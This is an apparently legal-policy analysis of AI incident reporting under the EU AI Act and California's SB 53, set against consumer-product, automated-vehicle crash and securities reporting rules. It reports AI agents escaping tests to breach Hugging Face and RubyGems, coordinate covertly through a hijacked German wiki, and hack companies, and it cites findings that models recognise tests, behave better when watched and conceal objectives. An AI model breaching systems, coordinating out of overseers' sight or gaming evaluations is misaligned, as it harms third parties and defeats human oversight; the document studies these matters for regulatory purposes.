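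The Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office should therefore not infer a violation from the existence of a report, but the facts in the report may still show one. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes a technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. An honest "chain of events" in an incident report would have to include both facts, and a regulator could use them to argue that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

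### What counts as serious

The code's deadlines suggest that a serious cyberattack is always reportable. The act itself is less clear. Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, is serious if it results directly or indirectly in any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
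- infringement of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list of serious incidents does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the Commission has interpreted serious incidents to include them, but that its guidance is not binding. They say the definition arguably does not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it does, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

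The definition is hard to apply to Article 55 because legislators wrote it for systems, while the article deals with models. The act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds software such as a chat window. This probably doesn't matter much for runaway agents, because an agent is a model connected to tools and can reasonably be called a system. It matters more for stolen weights, because copying a file doesn't cause an AI system to malfunction and doesn't by itself kill anyone or disrupt anything. The code gives developers five days to report such a theft, but under the act's definition they might not have to report it at all.

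Much of the argument about cyberattacks depends on the word "property". If it includes data and computer services, breaking into a company's servers could seriously harm its property. If it means only physical things, an attacker would have to damage the machines themselves. EU product liability law lists the destruction of data separately from damage to property, which slightly favours the physical reading. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 includes the permanence of the damage among the factors for judging harm to property. On that test, a victim that restores its systems within days would have a weak case even if digital property counts. But the guidance is about high-risk systems, and the European Commission (2025) says in the draft that it does not cover the separate duty for models.

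Fundamental rights may offer a better route. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a breach that exposed customers' details could qualify without an argument over property. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the known agent attacks did not expose personal data, so this route would not cover them.

### Models that are not on the market

A developer has another possible defence if the model was still in testing. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore consider the act inapplicable to the recent test incidents, but it also quotes a Commission official who said the act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.

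OpenAI has a fairly strong argument on a literal reading of the act. It never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and it did not plan to test anything on Hugging Face's servers. The act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather reliable data, and an accident fits this definition poorly.

The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI released it on July 9, the day the attack began, according to Hardwareluxx, so at least one of the models involved was on the market for most or all of the episode. A similar issue arises when outsiders test a model already on sale. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google could hardly call the test pre-market research if the version involved was available to customers.

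The official's reading makes more sense as safety policy, because developers usually test their most capable models before anyone else can use them, often with the safeguards off. The code's incident duties also apply throughout a model's life, according to act legal. But an effect on the EU market is a strange way to decide which accidents count. An OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal might not qualify, even though the AI Office would learn as much about the model from that breach as from one in Belgium.

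### Why OpenAI reported one breach and not the other

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. In late July, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

OpenAI did not formally report what its agents had done in May to RubyGems, the public library of Ruby software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Independent researchers had made the incident public a week earlier.

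OpenAI does not appear to have explained the difference. Euractiv inferred that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident seems to have been the worst of its known incidents. That is plausible, but on a strictly literal reading OpenAI might not have had to report that incident either. A company can notify a regulator as a precaution without accepting that it was required to.

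OpenAI also disputes what happened at RubyGems. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports its claim that the agents used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to collect public information. In a statement published by Euractiv, OpenAI said much the same and added that it could not confirm claims that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. RubyGems' operator had to suspend new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files, which is hard to reconcile with harmless tasks. But if OpenAI believed its own account, it had no security breach to report.

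The company's treatment of a third incident supports this explanation. Between May 11 and July 2, agents used a neglected German wiki to exchange results and messages. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI knew about the episode but did not disclose it at the time. It later said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI seems to have considered whether its agents had breached someone's security, a test that is close to the code's five-day category and rather far from the act's definition.

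On the literal reading, OpenAI probably did nothing wrong over RubyGems. Nobody died, the suspension was reversible, and the operator could delete the files. A company facing a large fine can also fairly argue that it should not have to guess what "serious" means. (If the packages designed to steal passwords succeeded, the rights category might still apply.)

The purposive reading starts from the aim of Article 55, which is part of a set of duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office cannot supervise that work if it hears only about irreversible harm. EU courts generally consider a law's purpose and context as well as its wording. The phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" is broad, and the Commission has already said that breaches count. On this view, OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident once it learned that its agents had disrupted the site, and the July breach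 made that incident more significant because the two together showed a pattern.

The purposive reading is the better one for RubyGems, where an outside organisation had to shut down part of its service. A report would have been a small burden for OpenAI, and the code it signed sets a deadline for this type of event. The case is much weaker for the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline would apply. If "serious incident" covered every unexpected action, the word "serious" would have no meaning. No court has decided between the readings, and the Commission could reduce the uncertainty most easily by asking legislators to add breaches and loss of control to the definition.

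OpenAI has since tried to fill part of the gap voluntarily. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16 with six reports, commits the company to disclosing unexpected model behaviour. OpenAI sets the terms of these disclosures and can change them, and publishing one does not satisfy Article 55.

### Asking questions without a report

The AI Office can ask a developer for information whether or not an incident was reportable. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said the first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Commission had told reporters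 on September 1 that it had written to more than 30 AI providers.

California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incomplete information as well as for a missing report. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

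The Next Web reported that the office's enforcement unit had only 36 people when its powers began in August. A developer could also argue that the research exemption protects its test environments from the office's questions as well as from the reporting duty. It would have more trouble refusing questions about the security of models it already sells. By mid-October the Commission had announced no violations or penalties.

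### Who can use the reports

A deployer gets little direct benefit from an incident report it cannot read. Developers must give technical documentation to businesses that build on their models, and Article 89 lets those businesses complain to the AI Office that a developer has broken the rules. A complaint could lead the office to demand a correction, but the act gives the deployer no compensation for having trusted a false or missing report. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that developers who sign the code must let customers and third parties report incidents to them, and must watch the press, research papers and incident databases for other incidents.

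Foreign regulators may see more information about incidents than European customers do. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites Article 78(5), which allows the Commission to share confidential information with authorities outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. American officials could in principle learn from the Commission about an American company's incident that state law did not require the company to report. Members of the public can request documents under the EU's general access law, but the Commission can deny requests in order to protect commercial interests or an open investigation.

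Outsiders may even be unable to tell whether a report exists. When asked about the German wiki in early September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web took this to mean that OpenAI had reported the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on September 18 that it had not. Regnier's statement, as quoted by ABC Color, does not identify the incident, so he may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. He declined to say when the report had arrived. A public list giving only the developer, the incident and the filing date would have settled the matter without revealing how the agents behaved.

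## Correcting a public safety record, from consumer products to the Cruise crash

The AI reporting laws in Europe and the American states contain few rules for reports that turn out to be wrong. Two older American systems have dealt with this problem for years. Reports to SaferProducts.gov, a public database of consumer-product hazards, come mostly from people outside the company that made the product, and they sometimes get the facts wrong. The federal order on automated-vehicle crashes relies on reports from the companies themselves, which may leave facts out, as the robotaxi company Cruise did in 2023.

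### From complaint to publication

Congress ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, to create the database in 2008. Under the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title, consumers, public agencies, health professionals, child-care providers and emergency services can all submit reports. The Commission's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2021), define consumers broadly enough to include a victim's lawyer or a bystander who saw the accident. The Commission publishes a report only if it contains all of these:

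- a description of the product
- the name of a manufacturer, or of the company whose label is on the product
- a description of the harm or risk
- the date of the incident, at least approximately
- the category of person reporting, such as consumer or doctor
- that person's name and postal address, which the Commission does not publish
- a statement that the report is true to the best of the person's knowledge
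- consent to publication

Harm includes a risk of injury, so unlike most of the AI laws, the database covers near misses, such as a cot that collapsed while the baby was in another room. It does not cover complaints that are only about a product's price or quality.

The Commission then works to a short timetable. The last column of the table shows how it applies to a report that arrives on Monday, March 2, 2026.

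| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commission sends the report to the manufacturer | 5 business days, where practicable | March 9 |
| Commission publishes the report | 10 business days after sending it | March 23 |
| Publication if someone has alleged a material inaccuracy | Up to 5 more days | March 30 |

The last date treats the five extra days as business days. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did the same in *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), putting the total maximum at 20 business days. If a report lacks a model or serial number, the Commission asks for one, or for a photograph, and publishes on the 15th business day after sending the report to the manufacturer. It can't refuse to publish just because the number is missing.

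### What the manufacturer can do

A manufacturer's simplest response to a report is to comment on it. If the manufacturer asks for publication and confirms that the comment is true to the best of its knowledge, the Commission normally publishes it alongside the report. The Commission does not have to decide which account is correct.

The manufacturer can also ask the Commission to redact trade secrets. If the request arrives in time, the Commission either rules on it before publication or withholds the disputed passage until it has ruled.

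A claim of material inaccuracy is harder to win, because the information must be false or misleading and important enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. Naming the wrong manufacturer could meet that test, but misspelling a street name would not. The claimant must identify the exact passage, supply evidence and say what correction they want. Anyone may make a claim, before or after publication, so a consumer can also challenge a manufacturer's comment. The Commission recommends keeping the claim to five pages, including attachments, for a faster decision.

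If the Commission agrees that information in a report is materially inaccurate, it can leave the information out, correct it or add an explanation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it should correct or explain the information rather than exclude the whole report where possible. If the material is already online, the Commission must act within seven business days of deciding that it is wrong. The U.S. Code sets no deadline for that decision, so a false report could stay online for months while the Commission investigates.

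Before 2011 the Commission had to publish on schedule even if it hadn't finished examining a claim. Congress then added the five-day pause, which helps a manufacturer that can quickly show it never made the product, but helps much less in a dispute about what caused an injury.

The Commission must also display a clear notice that it does not guarantee the accuracy, completeness or adequacy of the database. The notice appears on printed copies too. A shopper who avoids a pram because of an entry could hardly argue that the Commission had vouched for the report. China's list of AI services would benefit from a similar notice.

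### Company Doe's secret lawsuit

The first company to challenge a report in court did so anonymously. A local government agency had reported an infant's death to the Commission and attributed it to the company's product. The company replied that the report was confusing and contradictory. The Commission removed some passages and proposed several new versions, but the company rejected them all and sued in 2011 to prevent publication.

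The company also asked to sue under a false name and keep the court papers secret, because an open lawsuit would reveal what it wanted to keep off the database. The trial judge left that request undecided for nine months while the entire case proceeded in secret. In July 2012 he ruled for "Company Doe", finding that the report was materially inaccurate and did not describe a harm related to the use of the product. He permanently barred the Commission from publishing the report in the database and let the company choose what to black out of his opinion.

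The Commission appealed and then withdrew. Three consumer groups continued but challenged only the secrecy. In April 2014 the Fourth Circuit held that the sealing violated the public's First Amendment right of access to court records, and that the judge should not have let the company use a false name. A company's fear for its reputation was not a sufficient reason, especially in a case against a government agency. The court particularly criticized the hiding of the docket, which lists the documents filed in a case, because nobody can object to the sealing of a document they don't know exists.

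Judge Hamilton, one of the three judges, agreed only reluctantly. He thought a false report could ruin a company online before any correction caught up with it, and he would have decided differently if Company Doe had produced expert evidence of severe and irreparable economic harm. His worry is reasonable, but the company had already won the remedy the statute offers, a ban on publishing the report in the database, and that ban stayed in force.

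Company Doe turned out to be Ergobaby, a maker of baby carriers. *Unredacted Company Doe (Ergobaby) Opinion Released* (National Law Review, 2014) reports that the trial judge's opinion, more than 70 pages long, became public in full that June. The lawsuit probably drew more attention to the report than the database would have, but readers could also see why the judge had rejected the report.

### What Cruise left out

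In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It used an existing general power to require reports, so it did not need a new statute. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing authorities could similarly address some risks that AI incident reports uncover.

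On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

At the time, the order required a company to report a crash this serious within one day of learning of it and to update the report on the tenth day, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA later found that neither of Cruise's first two reports mentioned the dragging. Without that detail, the crash looked like one that a human driver had started and a robotaxi had failed to avoid. The dragging revealed a separate fault in Cruise's software, which had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car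 was programmed to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to correct this.

The car's cameras had recorded the whole event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended at the car's first stop, and that they had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had played, or tried to play, the full video at meetings with officials. A poor internet connection interfered with some showings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

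If that account is right, Cruise may not have meant to hide the video, but its written reports were seriously incomplete. An agency that receives thousands of reports can't be expected to find the most important fact in a video call.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 for withholding information about the crash |
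| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine for a false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

The fines come to $2,112,500. Cruise agreed to pay the criminal fine in a deferred prosecution agreement. The suspension was far more damaging because it took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

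### The order since 2025

That month, Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* described a Reuters report that President-elect Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the order. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed some of its requirements. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

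It covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or if an air bag inflated. The same deadline applies when a vehicle needed towing, but only if the crash involved an automated driving system, which does all the driving. Reports of less serious crashes involving those systems are due by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company must still report the crash if its vehicle hit something or was the only one involved.

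The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. Under New York's AI act, the clock starts only when the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. NHTSA's rule makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its own inquiry, but it also produces more reports that turn out to be wrong.

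Under the current order, Cruise's first report would have been due on October 7. New facts about a serious crash are due by the 15th of the month after the company learns of them. If Cruise had discovered the dragging on October 8, it could have waited 38 days, until November 15, to report it. A company that finds an error in a filed report must tell NHTSA as soon as possible.

A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, the penalty for a single violation would exceed the $1 million cap in California's SB 53 on the 36th day. Cruise's $1.5 million settlement with NHTSA was about 1% of the current federal maximum.

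### What the crash data cannot show

NHTSA publishes the reports as files that anyone can download. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative. The first two matter mostly to engineers. But a company would use the narrative to describe what a car did after a collision, so the public could miss a fact like the dragging even if the company had reported it to NHTSA.

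According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, with data to May 15, 2026, two companies may report the same crash if they have different information, and some duplicates remain in the totals. NHTSA adds a shared incident number so that readers can match the reports, but the match can fail if a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.

Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million miles. The second company's crash rate is five times the first's (10 per million miles, compared with 2), but the public files would show only that the first had ten times as many crashes. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report its vehicle numbers and mileage as well.

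Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. A manufacturer whose cars send it data after every crash files more reports than one that hears about crashes only when owners complain. Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes by late 2024, including 40 of the 45 fatal ones. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina quoted by Engadget, pointed out that Tesla had more such cars on the road and collected more real-time crash data than other companies. An AI register that counted incidents without recording how much people used each model would have the same problem and would penalise developers that searched their logs carefully.

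In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA described the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects and declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It does not intend the data for safety rankings. It plans to turn the order into a formal regulation. The present order expires in April 2028, three years after it was issued.

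### Mistaken reports about AI models

If California published the AI incident reports it receives from the public, some would certainly be wrong. A customer may not know which model runs a bank's chatbot, and may blame OpenAI for something an Anthropic model did. A screenshot can also omit the instructions that led to a shocking answer.

An AI registry could adapt the product database's procedure for such errors. It could send each report to both the deployer and the developer, give them ten business days to comment, and then publish the report with their comments and a disclaimer. A company that wanted a correction would have to provide evidence. This is fair because the company usually has the logs, while the person complaining may have only a screenshot. If the screenshot is real but names the wrong model, the registry should correct the name and keep the rest.

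Passages that explain how to get past a model's safeguards need different treatment. The registry could hide them until it decides whether to publish them, as the Commission does with alleged trade secrets, and post a general warning in their place.

Requiring a name and address would discourage some false reports, but probably not an organised campaign that used AI to write thousands of them. The registry would need staff to filter these out, and a long backlog would leave honest reports unpublished too.

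### Incomplete reports by developers

A comment procedure would not have revealed what Cruise left out, because the company wrote the report and had no reason to object to it. More specific questions would be a better protection for a developer's own reports. Incident forms could include questions about what the model did after the first sign of trouble, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and which facts the developer does not yet know. NHTSA already requires a company to explain any answer it cannot give. A false "no" to a specific question is also easier to penalise than an omission from a short and plain statement.

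The authority also needs evidence the developer has not selected. In the Cruise case this was the full video, and for an AI agent it would be the complete activity log. Audits can test whether a company's reports match its internal records, though usually long after the event. Victims could help sooner if they were allowed to comment on a developer's report, as manufacturers can on consumers' reports. Hugging Face, for example, knew things about the July attack that OpenAI did not.

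Developers also need to be able to add facts later, as the EU's staged reports require. NHTSA requires updates but does not require companies to look for further details. That rule would be too weak for AI incidents, because those details may be in the developer's logs, which nobody else can search.

### Amendments that leave the original visible

A company cannot edit a crash report after submitting it. To update the report, the company files a new, complete version under the same report number, and NHTSA includes both initial reports and updates in its public files. Readers can therefore compare a company's first account with its later ones. However, a company can ask NHTSA to replace an erroneous report, and the order does not say whether the old version stays public. The public files also give dates only by month, so outsiders cannot check whether a company met a five-day deadline.

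An AI registry should publish the exact date of each version, what changed, and when the developer learned the new fact. The table shows a hypothetical report on an agent that entered a supplier's server.

| Version | Filed | Change | When the developer learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 5 | First report. It is unknown whether the agent copied any data. | May 3 |
| 2 | May 20 | The agent copied 300 customer records. | May 18 |
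| 3 | June 8 | Corrects the model version named in the first two reports. | June 5 |

A deployer who checked the register on May 12 could not have learned about the customer records from it. If the developer had overwritten the first report, a court might later assume the deployer had read about them. The last column would help expose a case like Cruise's. If the developer's logs proved that it knew about the records on May 3, the first report would have been false and version 2 would be a late correction.

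Permanent visibility is harder to justify for an outsider's accusation that turns out to be false. The registry could replace the text with a dated note giving the reason for the removal, without repeating the accusation. It would keep the original in its internal records, where a court could still obtain it. The U.S. Code requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to tell Congress each year how many reports it has corrected or removed. An AI registry could publish the same figure for each developer, which would help readers judge whether companies were using the procedure to fix errors or to suppress complaints.

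## Securities filings and who may rely on them

Cruise paid more than $2 million in fines over its crash reports, all to public authorities. A business that lost money by trusting those reports had no claim to the fines. American securities law, by contrast, lets investors sue over false statements by companies. Since the 1930s, Congress and the courts have worked out which investors can sue, over which documents, and whether they need to have read them.

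The table sets out the main rules. Sections 11 and 18 are both in the U.S. Code, with section 11 under the heading *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*. Rule 10b-5 is a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the share markets. A fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

| | Section 11 (1933) | Section 18 (1934) | Rule 10b-5 (1942) |
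|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Registration statement, as it stood when it took effect | Any document "filed" under the Securities Exchange Act | Any statement connected with trading in a security |
| Error | Material untruth, or omission of a required fact | Materially false or misleading statement | Material untruth or half-truth |
| Who can sue | Buyers of the registered shares who did not know of the error | Buyers and sellers who did not know, if the statement affected the price | Buyers and sellers |
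| Reliance | Usually no proof needed | Claimant must prove it | Claimant must prove it, but a court may presume it |
| State of mind | No excuse for the company. Others can prove reasonable care. | Defendant escapes by proving good faith and lack of knowledge | Claimant must prove intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Damages | Fall in value, counted from no more than the offering price | Loss caused by the reliance | Loss caused by the falsehood |

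### Buyers in a public offering

A registration statement is the document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Under section 11, buyers can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the statement, the banks that underwrote the sale, and accountants or other experts for the parts they certified.

Buyers do not have to prove that they relied on the filing unless they bought after the company published an earnings statement covering at least the first 12 months after the filing took effect. Even then, they can prove reliance without having read the filing. Someone who bought on a broker's advice, for example, could have relied on it indirectly.

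Once a buyer proves a material error, the company cannot defend itself by showing it was careful. A director or bank can, but only by proving they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. The test is the care a prudent person would take with their own property. This gives wealthy banks a strong reason to question a company's claims before the public sees them, but no bank has to vouch for the claims in a system card.

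### "Filed" and "furnished"

Section 18 covers annual reports and other documents that listed companies file after going public. It is much harder to use because courts generally expect the claimant to have known of the particular false statement and acted on it, which most small shareholders cannot show.

Section 18 applies only to documents that companies "file", and the SEC adjusts liability by letting them "furnish" some documents instead. When a company announces its annual results, it normally furnishes the press release to the SEC. Section 18 does not apply to the release, and neither does section 11 unless the company incorporates the release into a registration statement. The same figures later appear in the annual report, which the company files. An investor who reads a false figure in both documents has a section 18 claim only over the annual report. Rule 10b-5 covers both, so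 a company can still be liable for lying in a furnished document.

Regulators can deliberately choose whether a report is "filed" or "furnished". In 2010 the SEC proposed letting companies furnish reports on minerals from conflict zones in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its final 2012 rule required companies to file them instead, which exposed the companies to liability under section 18.

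A legislature could use the same technique for AI by requiring developers to file a model's version, intended uses and test scores, but only to furnish their estimates of catastrophic risk. The public would see both, but a deployer could sue over a false test score and not over a risk estimate that proved wrong. Because section 18 covers only securities, the AI statute would need its own liability clause to give the labels "filed" and "furnished" any effect.

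### Relying on a price

Rule 10b-5 would be nearly as hard to use as section 18 if every shareholder had to prove that they had read the false statement. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial company, had falsely denied three times in public that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who sold before it announced the merger missed the higher price.

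The Court allowed the shareholders a presumption of reliance. In an efficient market, the share price reflects public information about a company, including any lies the company has told. A person who trades at the market price relies on that price and so, indirectly, on the lies. To use the presumption, the shareholders must show that the statement was public and material, that the market was efficient, and that they traded after the lie and before the truth came out. The company can rebut the presumption by proving that its statement did not affect the price.

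Deployers could not easily use this argument. A developer sets the price of access to its model, and that price does not drop within minutes when someone finds a flaw. A deployer that pays it has therefore not relied on a market price that reflects the system card, and would have to prove that it or an adviser had actually used the card.

Shareholders, however, can sue under Rule 10b-5 over false statements in documents that were never filed. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, investors read its system cards and safety blog posts, and a false statement in them can move the share price. After listing, a developer can therefore face private liability for a web page that previously carried almost none.

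### When a company says nothing

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court limited investors' ability to sue under Rule 10b-5 over a company's silence. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. An international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, due in 2020, threatened demand for that oil, but the company did not discuss the limit in its filings. When it disclosed in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, argued that SEC rules had required the company to warn investors about the limit.

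The Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak, though a half-truth still does. Cruise's crash reports resemble a half-truth because they described the collision but left out the dragging. A developer that never reports an incident, and makes no statement that the incident would contradict, has made only a pure omission.

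Section 11 is different because it expressly covers failure to state a required fact. An AI statute that gave private parties a remedy would need similar wording. Otherwise a developer could face claims for filing an incomplete incident report but not for filing nothing.

Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, according to CNA. The rule covers attacks that endanger the company's own systems or data, so a developer whose agent broke into someone else's servers might have nothing to report under it.

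### Information that a statute requires

Outside securities law, a deployer would have to look to the common law, the rules judges have made through their decisions. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of that law by the American Law Institute, has two provisions on information that a statute requires. They do not bind courts, but many courts follow the Restatement on misrepresentation.

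Section 536 deals with fraud. It applies when a statute requires someone to file, record or publish information to protect a particular class of people. A person in that class can recover financial loss if:

- the filer made a fraudulent misrepresentation in the required information
- the person justifiably relied on it
- the loss came from the type of transaction in which the statute was meant to protect them

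Section 552(3) similarly extends liability for careless statements. A business that negligently gives out false information is normally liable only to the limited group it meant to guide. If it had a public duty to give the information, it is liable to the whole class the duty was meant to benefit, again only for the transactions the statute was meant to cover.

Suppose a law requires insurers to publish their reserves to protect policyholders, and one insurer carelessly overstates its reserves. A customer who bought a policy because of the figure could recover under section 552(3). A landlord who leased the insurer an office because of the same figure probably could not, even if the landlord lost just as much money.

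### Are deployers a protected class?

California's SB 53 mainly protects potential victims of a catastrophe. A retailer whose chatbot invents refund policies suffers a different kind of harm, and it is not obvious that the legislature wanted to protect the retailer when it buys access to a chatbot.

The act's history also counts against the retailer. SB 1047, an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was vetoed, would have tied developers' liability to their safety protocols. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Wiener describes SB 53 as a move away from liability and towards transparency. A judge could reasonably infer that legislators did not mean to give customers a new claim through the common law.

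Deployers have a stronger argument for some fields than for others. Customers need the basic facts in a release report, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions, though these would hardly help a state official prevent a biological attack. If a developer falsely listed medical triage as an intended use, a hospital software firm could plausibly claim to belong to the class this field was meant to benefit. A similar claim based on the summary of catastrophic-risk assessments looks weak unless the loss came from a catastrophe. No court appears to have decided either point.

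Confidential incident reports cannot support a claim of this kind at all. A deployer that never saw a report did not rely on it.

The deployer's position is somewhat stronger in the European Union, where the AI Act requires developers to give documentation directly to businesses that build on their models. The act does not provide for compensation, but national law may. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, a person who breaches a law meant to protect another person must pay for the resulting damage. A German software firm could argue that the documentation requirement is such a law. The developer would reply that the requirement exists to make the firm's product safe for the public, not to protect the firm's profits.

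### Who enforces the AI laws

None of the main AI reporting laws gives a deployer its own right to damages for a false filing. Public authorities enforce them instead: the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the European Commission for general-purpose models in the EU. SB 53 does let employees sue an employer that punishes them for protected whistleblowing.

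California and New York preserve claims under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a person who lost money through an unlawful business practice sue, and the state's courts have allowed such suits over breaches of statutes that contain no private right of action. A deployer could argue that a false release report was an unlawful practice. It would have to prove reliance, and the developer would answer that the legislature reserved enforcement for the attorney general. If the deployer won, it could get only an injunction or its money back. A deployer that paid $200,000 for the model and lost $3 million when its product failed would recover at most $200,000.

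### One safety claim in two files

The legal effect of a company's statement depends heavily on where the company makes it. For its share sale, Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) about risks that it also discusses in its safety reports, such as the risk that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

Anthropic had made this point in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that evaluators at Anthropic and two outside organisations found the model much better than its predecessors at spotting tests. Fortune (2025) reported that signs of this awareness appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic called the finding an urgent sign that its tests had to become more realistic, but said it did not undermine the conclusion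 that the model was safe.

A year later, the company gave investors a more pessimistic account. In its September draft of the prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to investors, it called models' awareness of testing "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the version filed on October 26. In that version, Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The change in tone may reflect newer models as well as a different audience.

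SB 53 was not yet in force when the Sonnet 4.5 card came out, so the table compares the registration statement with a hypothetical release report that makes the same claim today.

| | Registration statement | Release report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue if the claim is materially false | Buyers of the registered shares, and the SEC | California's attorney general |
| Does careful, honest work excuse the company? | Not against buyers | Yes, if the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
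| Most the company could owe | About $93.5 billion to all buyers together | $1 million per violation, to the state |
| What a deployer gets under these rules | Nothing, unless it also bought shares | Nothing |

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1,127,000,000 shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That total is more than 93,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, though an actual damages award would be far smaller because it depends on how much the shares fell.

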